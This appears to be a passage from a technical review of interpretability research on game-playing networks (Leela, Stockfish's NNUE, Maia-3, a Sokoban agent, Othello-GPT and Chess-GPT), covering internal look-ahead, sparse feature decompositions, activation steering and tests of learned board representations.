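For example, suppose a layer gives a 70% probability to a move that improves the king's safety by 20 centipawns and 30% to one that worsens it by 40. The layer's preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = +2 centipawns. Early and middle layers favour attacking the opponent's king and making threats. Later layers put more weight on the player's own king safety and on reducing the opponent's threats.

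They then pushed the network the other way. They computed the direction g in which a change in activity would most increase the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, using positions from ordinary games, and subtracted it at layer 13:

h_new = h − 0.5 × (average size of h) × g.

With this push, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. In the general test, on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, the push raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles that it had got wrong without the push and failed 129 that it had got right. Pushes in random directions did far worse in this test.

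This is good evidence that a preference for safety affects the network's choice, but weaker evidence that the push works by recovering solutions the network had already found. In the general test, the network with the push solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. With the totals, these percentages imply that roughly 240 of the 519 newly solved puzzles had never been solved at any layer. The push therefore seems to favour aggressive moves in general, which are correct unusually often in puzzles. In an ordinary game, where most sacrifices are mistakes, the push could do more harm than good.

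The last layer adds almost 600 Elo in the tournament between layers, so removing it would weaken the network. Training on the forgotten puzzles would have taught the network the correct moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. Most likely, the positions never came up in training, and a preference that helps in most games carried over to them. Four other Leela networks of different sizes also forget solutions, but the study traced the causes in only one network.

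### Internal search or stored patterns?

In a comment on Jenner's post about the look-ahead paper, p.b. argues that all this evidence fits a network that has only memorised tactical patterns. Such a network might first learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. It would need information about h4 to apply the pattern, so patching h4 would spoil its answer. p.b. thinks the methods can't distinguish look-ahead from memorised patterns even in principle, because they show that the information is present but not how it got there.

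Jenner replies that there is a continuous range between the two. A network could learn the pattern for these exact squares, or for its mirror image, or learn more generally that the h-pawn can't really protect g6 because capturing would expose the king. Jenner puts Leela's network somewhere in the middle because its attention heads seem to do the same job in many different positions. p.b. still counts a broad pattern as a pattern, and takes looking ahead to mean playing the moves through and checking the result, which should work even for a mating combination that never occurred in training.

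If Leela's network searches at all, it must follow very few lines. Even with perfect move ordering, an alpha-beta search seven plies deep would have to score about 1.5 million final positions. The network has only 15 layers, and each outputs 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers.

The forgotten puzzles also count against a search that decides the move. A program that had found a forced mate in two by searching would play it instead of a quiet move. In Leela's network, information about the mate seems to be one of several influences on the choice. The experiments also haven't found the other parts of a search, such as scoring the position at the end of a line and passing that score back to the start. The weak effect of the opponent's squares also fits poorly with the search explanation, because minimax depends on the opponent's replies, although these puzzles were chosen to have obvious replies.

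A pure store of separate patterns doesn't fit the evidence well either. It doesn't readily explain why one head links the first and third moves, and the third and fifth, across thousands of different puzzles, or why the rook heads work from squares that the rook hasn't reached yet. I think the evidence best supports a mixture, in which general parts of the network trace what a piece could do from a future square and learned patterns determine when those parts are used. The separate heads for mating and other lines, and the much stronger effects after sacrifices, suggest that the patterns matter a good deal. Cruz says that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

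p.b. proposes an experiment that might. Train a network to predict both the best move and whether there is a forced mate, but remove one tactical motif from the mate examples only. The network would still learn to play the moves of that motif. If it looks ahead, it could follow those moves to the end and recognise the mate, while a network relying on patterns would never have learned to connect that motif with mate. Jenner expects the network to pass for a narrow motif in any case, because both predictions would share most of their computation, and is less sure about a broad one, such as all mates on the back rank. A pass on a narrow motif would therefore settle little between them.

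Another test, which needs no retraining, would be to sort puzzles by how often their motif occurs in Leela's public training games and, separately, by solution length. If the network mainly searches, long solutions should be hard for it even when the motif is common, whereas if it mainly matches patterns, rare motifs should be hard even when the solution is short.

The patching so far has removed information from a position where the sacrifice works, but it could also add information to one where it fails. One could start with the board where a pawn on h6 spoils the mate and copy in the numbers at h4 from the original board. If those numbers contain something like "a rook here gives mate", the network should switch to the knight sacrifice, even though it no longer works. It would be more interesting to copy the numbers from a puzzle with a different mating pattern. If the network still chose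 the sacrifice, it would have a general way of recording that a future move succeeds, which a network that had learned only separate patterns wouldn't need.

### What carries over to Stockfish's network

Stockfish's network has no policy head, but that alone doesn't rule out look-ahead, because an evaluation can depend on future moves as much as a choice of move can. The conference version of the look-ahead paper reports that the results also hold for Leela's value head, probably because the policy and value heads share the rest of the network.

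The shallow design of Stockfish's network is a bigger obstacle. In Leela's network, information from h4 reaches g6 at around the twelfth layer, after many exchanges between squares. Stockfish's network has only a few layers, with no attention and no separate storage for each square, so it has little capacity to work out the consequences of one move and then use them to judge another. It could still detect the knight sacrifice as a pattern, using clipped sums, just as it could detect a fork. Stored patterns are therefore a much more plausible explanation for Stockfish's network than for Leela's.

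The threat inputs don't change this much, because they cover only occupied squares. Both g6 and h4 are empty at the start of the puzzle, so no threat input records that the knight can reach g6 or that the rook can reach h4.

Stockfish hardly needs its network in this puzzle, because it doesn't use it on the two positions that matter most. The knight's move puts Black in check, so Stockfish doesn't run the network there. It may run the network after Black's capture, but one ply later the rules code detects checkmate. When Leela plays without search, its network has to account for the whole combination in a single pass.

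Look-ahead would be more useful to Stockfish's network at the end of a long branch. If the search stops 20 plies down, one move before a sacrifice like this, the quiescence search may not try it, since the knight captures nothing. A network that recognised the combination would in effect extend the search by a few plies. To test whether Stockfish's network does this, one could evaluate each pair of original and altered positions from the look-ahead study without search, then repeat the comparison with a similar alteration that leaves the combination intact. If the score fell much more when the alteration spoiled the combination, the network's evaluation would depend at least partly on the combination. This result wouldn't show whether the network had looked ahead or recognised a pattern. A network large enough to recognise such combinations reliably might also slow the engine enough to outweigh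 the benefit.

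## Taking game-playing networks apart

The look-ahead experiments follow one kind of information through Leela's network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to break down everything a larger Leela network, BT4, does between receiving the board and choosing a move. BT4 has 15 layers and uses 1,024 numbers for each square. Without search, it solved 99.6% of their mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of their mate-in-five puzzles.

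### More features than numbers

Studying a network's neurons one at a time seldom explains much, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, meaning a particular combination of neuron activations.

For example, two numbers can hold three features:

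A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2).

Multiplying the stored pair by a feature's direction, number by number, and adding the results gives the reading for that feature. If only A is present, the readings for A, B and C are 1, −½ and −½, and clipping the negative values to 0 leaves only A. If A and B are both present, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so A and B both show up at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are present at once, which is true of most chess patterns.

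### Replacing the layers with sparse parts

To find the directions, Lin and colleagues trained a substitute for each part of the network. Besides attention, each of BT4's layers has a feed-forward step, which works on each square separately. The substitute for this step is a transcoder:

z = Top-K(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D.

Here x is the list of 1,024 numbers at one square. The first line computes a value for each of 16,384 features, keeps the 30 highest and sets the rest to zero. The second line multiplies each remaining value by its feature's column in W_D, then adds the results and a fixed column b_D to get the output ŷ. Training adjusts the weights until ŷ is close to the original step's output. This sum resembles the first layer of Stockfish's network, except that the transcoder's features are learned in training, while Stockfish's developers chose theirs.

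For attention they used low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. Each Lorsa feature moves a single number between squares:

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w · x_j).

The product w · x_j measures how strongly square j has some property, and A_ij is the weight of the link that carries it to square i. The separate terms of the sum show which squares the value came from. Each layer again has 16,384 features, with 30 active on each square.

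The sparse parts reproduce the original steps only approximately. The explained variance (R², as above) is over 0.6 for every part, and the average error is less than 30% of the average size of the output. The fit is poorer for attention in the middle layers. Lin and colleagues report these figures for each part separately, but not how well BT4 plays with all 30 parts replaced at once, when the errors could build up. The share of its play that the sparse parts account for is therefore unknown.

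The interventions avoid some of this problem because they alter the original network. The researchers read a feature's value from the sparse part, then add that feature's column to BT4's own activations or subtract it from them. Whatever the sparse parts fail to reproduce still affects the move, but it is missing from the explanation.

### What the features respond to

Three chess players scored features from 1 to 5 on how consistently each feature responded to a single pattern and on how complex that pattern was. The strongest player was rated above 2100 and the weakest above 1000.

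| | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Individual neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The low score for neurons is what we would expect from superposition. The Lorsa features might have scored higher if the players had seen which squares the values came from, but Lin and colleagues hid this to keep the comparison blind.

They also wrote a rule for each of 21 features and used a program to check it. Precision is the percentage of the feature's active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the percentage of squares fitting the rule where the feature is active.

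| Rule | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Squares next to own king | 1 | 100% | 54.9% |
| Squares own knight can reach | 5 | 100% | 61.3% |
| Squares own bishop can reach | 7 | 86.3% | 65.8% |
| Squares own bishop can reach | 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Target of the network's top move | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |

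Low recall may mean that the rule is too broad. If the network has several features for different kinds of mate threat, each will miss most of the threats that the rule covers. The low precision of some tactical features is harder to explain. For example, a third of the squares where the mate-threat feature is active don't fit its description. The 21 features are a tiny selection from the 491,520, some of which Lin and colleagues couldn't interpret.

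### A mate in one that the network undervalues

In the main example, White's queen on h3 can give checkmate by taking the pawn on h7. A bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and Black's rook on f7 can't capture it because Black's own knight on g7 is in the way. BT4 gives this move only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for capturing the knight with the f6 pawn and 26.1% for taking on d7 with the queen.

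| Intervention | Probability of the mate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut three bishop features' links from d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
| Subtract twice those features' contribution | 0.7% |
| Copy "defended by Black's rook" from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the "own pawn" feature on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the g2 pawn off the board | 91.7% |

The bishop features are in layers 1, 7 and 8 and have very similar columns, so the network appears to record the bishop's control of h7 several times. This would explain why cutting the three links has little effect. The fall to 0.7% is less informative than it looks, because subtracting a contribution twice not only removes it but also pushes the activity in the opposite direction.

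The rook intervention is more convincing. Black's rook defends g7 but not h7. When Lin and colleagues made the network treat h7 as defended too, the mate became less likely, and a later feature for checkmating squares fell by 31.5%.

They attribute BT4's cautious move to White's pawn on g2, which protects the queen on h3. In their view, the network gives this protection too much weight. But removing the pawn also changes which other moves are good. White's king seems to be on g1 and Black's queen on d7. Without the g2 pawn, if White captures on g7, Black's rook can recapture with check along the open g-file, and then Black's queen threatens to take White's. The network would therefore be right to reject the capture in that position.

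Probability taken from one move also has to go to others. If both rivals simply dropped out, the mate would rise to

28.8 / (100 − 35.8 − 26.1) ≈ 75.6%

without any change in its own score. Its score does rise as well, and the recapture on g7 doesn't explain why taking on d7 also becomes unlikely, so something in the network's treatment of the pawn may still be wrong. But the intermediate steps that Lin and colleagues tested are weak. Pushing down a feature for queen exchanges raised the mate's probability by only 3.6 percentage points, out of a total change of about 62.

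An explanation of this kind covers one position and a small part of the activity in it. Each position has 64 × 30 × 2 × 15 = 57,600 active features, counting every square separately, and the diagrams start from the 200 that most influence a move.

Lin and colleagues also compared the features behind the network's two favourite moves across many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and measured the overlap:

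overlap = features in both sets / features in either set.

The overlap averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features out of 100, and was 1.63% when the network was confident. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move. This fits the possibility, raised by the look-ahead experiments, that the network works out each move separately and compares them only at the end. In the knight sacrifice on g6, the sparse parts also show features for a rook attack on h4, and information from those features later reaches g6. This agrees with the patching results on a smaller Leela network.

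### Piece movement and the rules

The movement features are good evidence that BT4 has learned how the pieces move. If a feature is active in the sample only on squares a knight's move from the player's knight, it probably tracks knight moves.

A king may not move to an attacked square or one occupied by its own side, but the rule for the king feature covers every neighbouring square. The feature's recall is 54.9%, so it misses nearly half of the squares the rule covers. If the missing squares are mostly forbidden ones, the feature is closer to legal king moves than its label suggests, but if they are a random selection, it reflects only how a king moves. The data to check this must already exist.

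BT4's choice of moves can't settle the question, because Leela's code removes the illegal ones. Lin and colleagues likewise ranked only legal moves when they selected positions by the network's top two choices. If training also ignores the scores of illegal moves, it does nothing to keep them low, and the network could play perfectly while giving a high score to an illegal move by a pinned bishop. Researchers could look at the raw scores before the code removes any moves, and they wouldn't need sparse parts to do so.

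### A fuller account of planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no separate search program. The network has three layers and runs them three times before each move.

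Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square of the level. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that many directly store the plan. A high value in a "box right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the player will push it to the right. Some channels cover the next few moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions.

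They tested these labels by erasing what the channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%. By changing the box-movement channels, they also made the player take a different action of their choosing in 86.3% of cases.

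Because the plan is visible in the channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could read how the network builds it from the weights:

- The network starts short pieces of path at the boxes and the targets.
- Sets of weights called plan extension kernels lengthen each piece by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
- A wall or other obstacle produces a negative value, and the same kernels carry it back along the path, which erases a line that doesn't work.
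- Where two directions compete on a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one is left.

The researchers confirmed the last step on a level with two equally good routes. When they cut the links between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. They also used the mechanism to get the network, which had trained on 10 × 10 boards, to solve a 40 × 40 level. Multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4 let it maintain the long plan that level required.

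This is much closer to an internal search than anything researchers have found in Leela's network. The negative values carry a bad result at the end of a line back to its beginning, which the Leela experiments haven't shown. Lin and colleagues' explanation of the mate holds for one position, whereas this explanation comes from weights that the network uses on every level. It is still incomplete, since 21 channels have no label and the network has only parts of a model of how moves change the board.

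The job is easier in Sokoban because there is no opponent, pushing a box right works the same way everywhere on the board, and the network can reuse its weights to lengthen a plan. Leela's network has to account for an opponent's replies, and it goes through its layers only once for each position.

### Which layers a higher skill setting recruits

Explaining a network in one setting may not explain it in another. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, which imitates human players instead of trying to play the best move. Maia-3 receives a rating k as an input and turns it into a mixture of two learned lists of numbers:

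e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k) / 5000.

The weak list's share falls from 86% at a rating of 700 to 50% at 2500, while all the network's weights stay the same.

At each setting, Litman removed the network's 128 attention heads one at a time and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. The average depth of the effect is

Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect.

An effect that came half from layer 2 and half from layer 5 would have a depth of 3.5. For forks of king and queen, the depth increased at every rating step from 700 to 2500. In the eight-layer network, the total increase was 0.88 layers for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. More than half of the increase for knight forks came below a rating of 1100.

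As the rating rises, the calculation behind blunders also moves deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though blunders become less likely, so greater confidence doesn't explain the shift. One head in layer 2 contributes about the same amount at every rating, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 grow to account for 30% of the total effect on knight forks. The layer 5 head mostly links squares a knight's move apart. Litman suggests that the early head does a simple, general calculation and the later ones add more specialised ones, though this is based on how the heads behave in a single position.

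The puzzle results don't support the conclusion that the stronger settings look further ahead. Mates in one shifted by 0.15 layers more than the best other move in the same position, and mates in three by 0.12 more. The gap between those two figures is well within the margin of error. Sacrifices, which gave the clearest signs of look-ahead in Leela, showed no measurable extra shift.

### What a comparable study of Stockfish's network would involve

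Nobody seems to have published a study like this of Stockfish's network, but programmers have drawn its weights. ddobbelaere (2020), in *Analyze Stockfish NNUE weights*, wrote a script that draws the weights used in each of the first layer's 256 sums and marks some sums as "dead features". The developers' training program now includes a tool that makes similar pictures for newer networks. It can also show the difference between two networks and draw the small layers of all eight stacks.

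A first layer is the easiest to picture because its inputs have a known meaning. For deeper layers in image networks, *Visualizing Weights* recommends compressing the weights before drawing them. Even first-layer pictures have explained little. *Visualization of a NNUE*, posted by Shawn in August 2024, shows 1,024 small boards, one for each sum in a network of this type. Each square is coloured by the weight of a white bishop there. Shawn had earlier also drawn the network's response to particular positions, but removed that option because of "underwhelming results".

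Superposition could be one reason. For example, a single clipped sum can detect a passed pawn on e5 if the pawn adds 1 and every enemy pawn on d6, d7, e6, e7, f6 or f7 subtracts 1. The result is above zero only if no enemy pawn can block or capture the pawn as it advances. In a picture of the weights, this would appear as one bright square with six dark squares ahead of it. But the network has too few sums to use a separate one for every such pattern, so the same sum probably helps detect many others, and they all overlap in the picture.

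A study could train a sparse model on the clipped sums, as Lin and colleagues did on Leela's layers. The layers after the first are small enough to examine completely. According to cp4space, they had 17,500 parameters in the 2020 network, compared with 10.5 million in the first layer. In the 2025 version, the eight stacks of later layers have 8 × (15 + 32) = 376 outputs in total.

All eight stacks take their input from the same first layer, so researchers could use one sparse model for all of them and measure how each stack uses a given feature. A king in the centre should lower the evaluation in a middlegame and often raise it in an endgame. If the same feature has opposite effects in different stacks, the first layer encodes where the king is and the stacks determine how its position affects the evaluation.

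Other features worth looking for are open lines, opposite-coloured bishops, pieces that can't move and weaknesses around the king. As in the study of Leela, a program could calculate precision and recall for each, and a network with random weights could serve as a control. To test whether a feature matters, researchers could remove it and record the change in the evaluation, then run the search with the altered network to see whether the engine's move changes too.

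The best network to start with is probably the last one without threat inputs, because any attack features in it must have been learned. Stockfish's developers wrote that the new inputs let the engine "see" threatened pieces "more naturally", which suggests that earlier networks already detected some threats. If so, learned features for common attacks should appear in the older network and be rarer in the newer one, whose inputs already include those attacks. Stockfish 19 allows the same comparison for neighbouring pawns, since its network receives pawn pairs as inputs.

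## Networks that see only lists of moves

Stockfish's and Leela's networks receive the board as input, so finding the board represented inside them would not be surprising. Some researchers have instead trained networks only on the moves of games, written as text. If a probe can recover the position from such a network much better than from an untrained one, the network must have learned to work it out from the moves.

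### A game as text

This is the start of a chess game in standard notation:

e4 e5 Nf3 Nc6 Bb5 a6

A model trained on such lists only has to predict what comes next. White can now play Ba4, because there is a bishop on b5, but not Bg5, because the other bishop is stuck behind the pawn on d2. That pawn hasn't moved, so it doesn't appear in the list. To rule out Bg5, the model has to keep track of the pieces that haven't moved as well as those that have, or find a shortcut that gives the same answer.

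*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) shows that, with the right notation, one can test this without a probe. In a notation that gives only squares, the same game becomes

e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5 a7a6

If a researcher adds "b5" to the end of the list of moves, the model has to predict which square the piece on b5 moves to. That piece is a bishop with only seven legal squares, all on its diagonals, so the researcher can check whether the prediction fits a bishop on b5.

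Much of the research uses Othello, which has simpler rules than chess. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must enclose a straight line of enemy discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the enclosed discs then change colour. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black plays C5, the new disc and the one on E5 enclose the white disc on D5, which turns black. White can then play C4, C6 or E6. The text of this game so far is just "C5", which doesn't record the change on D5. A disc can change colour many times in one game.

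### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. A GPT is a transformer that reads a sequence from left to right and predicts the next item. Othello-GPT had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 moves, and nothing in its input indicated that B4 and C4 are neighbouring squares. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games by strong human players.

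On new games, the first version's most likely move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on human games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised its games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that began with C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

The researchers then trained a probe for each square to tell whether it was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, compared with about 27% for an untrained network. When the probes were small neural networks, the error rate fell to 1.7% on the trained network but stayed above 25% on the untrained one, so the probes weren't working out the board on their own.

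Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by changing its internal activity until the probe's output showed a different colour on one square. They then compared the network's most likely moves with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's top eight and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Half of the 2,000 test cases used boards that can't occur in any legal game.

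In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler description of the same network by labelling each disc "mine" or "yours", according to whose turn it was, instead of black or white. Linear probes were right on up to 99.6% of squares with these labels, compared with about 75% when the labels were black and white.

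A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour is then

c = m × p,

where +1 means black. A linear probe can read m directly if the network stores it, but it can't multiply m by p, for the same reason that it couldn't detect opposite-coloured bishops in the earlier example. The labels "mine" and "yours" also suit the task better, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players. Stockfish's developers chose similar labels, "us" and "them", by hand.

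Because the code is linear, Nanda and colleagues could edit the network's representation of the board by adding a list of numbers to its activity. The table gives the average number of errors per position, measured against the legal moves on the edited board.

| Edit | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, possible boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, impossible boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
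| Nanda and colleagues, changing a colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The result for impossible boards is the strongest evidence that the network uses an internal board, because it can't have learned which moves usually follow a position that never occurs.

However, the network may not rely only on its internal board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and that this became more common towards the end. Most of the board is full by then, and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. The internal board still matters late in the game, since editing it at that stage reduced the average errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

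Later studies found the same kind of board in other networks. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe works even on a single-layer Othello-GPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without labelled examples, and call this considerably stronger evidence than the earlier studies. Their result makes it unlikely that the board is a quirk of one network, but the edits are better evidence that a network uses the board.

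### Chess-GPT

The clearest results for Othello came from networks trained on random games. Nanda and colleagues had little success with the network trained on human games, which left open whether a network could learn a board from ordinary play. Karvonen (2024) suspected that the human Othello dataset was too small, and in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* trained two networks on 16 million human chess games from Lichess. The networks process the games one character at a time, so "Nf3" is three separate items.

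The larger network, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64% against Stockfish 16 at its weakest setting, which Karvonen puts at roughly 1300 Elo. By the tenth turn, each of 100 sampled games differed from every game in the training data, so the network wasn't replaying memorized games.

For each square, Karvonen trained a linear probe to choose among 13 possibilities: empty, or one of the six kinds of piece on either side. The best probe was right on 99.6% of squares, or about one wrong square in every four positions. The same kind of probe was right on 74.7% of squares even on an untrained network, because at least half the squares in any chess position are empty and many pieces stay on their starting squares for a long time. The difference is clearer for individual pieces. For the opponent's bishops, the F1 score, which combines precision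 and recall, rose from 0.48 on the untrained network to 0.996 on the trained one.

Karvonen then deleted pieces from the internal board. If the network was about to move a pawn from c2 to c3, for example, Karvonen subtracted the probe's numbers for "my pawn on c2" from the network's activity, left the text of the game unchanged, and sampled five new moves. A move counted as a success if it was legal on a board without that pawn. Over 5,000 positions, the edit raised the success rate from 40.5% to 92.0%, though it also made other pawns harder to read. When Karvonen tried different strengths of the edit for each move, at least one produced legal moves about 98% of the time, which suggests that many of the failures came from the editing method.

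Human games also depend on the players' skill, which isn't recorded in the text. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. To test whether this estimate affects play, Karvonen averaged the network's activity separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 games by weak players, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the network's activity should make it play like a stronger player, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

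| Starting position | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

These are the larger network's scores against Stockfish's weakest setting. Random opening moves make a game look like one between weak players, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games that way. The network then seems to predict weak moves, even though it can play better ones, so its poor play after a strange opening is not good evidence that it has lost track of the board.

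### Many local rules instead of one algorithm

A probe can show that a network represents the board without showing how the network computes it. In 2024, researchers studied individual neurons in Othello-GPT to find out how it does this, and concluded that it probably uses a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate rules that are each usually right.

One neuron follows a rule about four neighbouring squares. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", meaning the opponent's. This is often correct, because the move may have captured the discs on B4 and C4 by trapping them between A4 and D4. If the move captured discs in another direction instead, later layers have to correct the mistake. The rule applies only to these squares, whereas a program written by a person would use the same few lines of code for every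 row.

The network seems to choose legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. Neurons in three of the later layers detect about 75% of these patterns almost perfectly, each for one particular move. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is a useful shortcut because corner squares are almost never legal early in the game. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

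*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) automates part of this work by translating each neuron's behaviour into a logical rule about the board. Like the earlier studies, it describes the network as first working out the board and then using it to predict legal moves. A network can assemble an accurate board from many local rules, so such rules are consistent with this description. However, they conflict with the idea that the network has learned the rules of Othello in the compact form a person would use to explain them.

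Othello-GPT can't keep one board and update it after every move, as a person would, because each layer of a transformer can use only what earlier layers have computed, for the current move and for previous ones. If the network finishes the board after move 29 in its sixth layer, the first six layers at move 30 can't use that board. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board move by move would take about 60 layers, one for each move of the longest game, and Othello-GPT has eight. It has to work out each position from the whole list of moves in a few steps, and a large set of approximate rules may be a sensible way to do that.

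The network's codes for the 64 squares are also related to one another. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) represents squares and colours separately, so that the code for "my disc on C4" combines a part for "C4" with a part for "mine". This suggests that the results of the local rules share a common format, even if the rules themselves don't.

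### Two routes to the same position

A model that represents the board correctly should treat two games the same way if they lead to the same position. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turn this into a test. They first show why counting legal moves isn't enough. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players drop discs until the board is full, a model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

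Their compression test takes two move lists that reach the same position, such as these:

- d4 d5 c4 e6
- c4 e6 d4 d5

The same continuations are legal after both lists. In the test, a model accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above a threshold, here 1%. Suppose the model continues the first list with Nc3 Nf6 Bg5, giving the moves probabilities of 30%, 40% and 12%. After the second list, it gives the same moves 25%, 35% and 0.4%. It accepts the continuation after the first list but rejects it after the second, so it fails on this pair. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair and gave a score of 0 if there was even one mismatch.

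The distinction test takes two different positions and checks whether the model treats them differently where it should. For example:

- e4 e5
- e4 e5 Ke2 Ke7 Ke1 Ke8

The pieces are on the same squares and the same moves are legal next, but in the second game both kings have moved, so neither player may castle. The shortest continuations that reveal the difference are five plies long, such as Nf3 Nc6 Bc4 Bc5 O-O, where O-O means castling. A model trained on move lists, unlike Stockfish's network, has the information to tell these positions apart, but testing only its next move wouldn't show whether it does.

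If T is the set of shortest continuations that are legal in the first position only, and M is the set that the model accepts only after the first move list, then

recall = share of T that the model also accepts only after the first list

precision = share of M that really is legal only in the first position.

Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT.

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
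|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on human games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Each network also played out whole games in which a random legal move occasionally replaced the one it chose. For the network trained on random games, almost all games were still legal when half its moves were replaced. For the network trained on human games, replacing 1% of the moves reduced the share of fully legal games from 100% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 5%.

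These results support the defenders as much as the critics, since the network in which Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues found the clearest representation of the board passes nearly perfectly. The network that failed was trained on far fewer and less varied games.

The compression score of 0.00 may also be too harsh. Human players choose their move order for a reason, so two orders that reach the same position can be evidence of different styles or levels of skill. As Chess-GPT shows, a good predictor of human moves may take this into account. It could then correctly give a move a probability of 1.2% after one list and 0.8% after the other, and fail the test because the two fall on either side of the threshold. The collapse after a few random moves is more serious, because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

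A high probe score doesn't guarantee a high compression score either. Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on random routes through Manhattan. A probe of the transformer identified the current intersection 99% of the time, but the transformer's compression score was only 0.50.

In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trained network relies on the board when it learns a new task. They gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on small sets of games with these labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board, and should often give different answers for different boards. On the first measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one without that training scored 0.71. On the second, they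 scored 0.62 and 0.84, respectively. Training on Othello had therefore not made the transformer rely more on the board when it learned new tasks.

The trained networks tended to give similar answers for different boards that had the same legal moves. When the researchers retrained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but recovered enough of the board for the legal moves to be correct, which was all its original task required.

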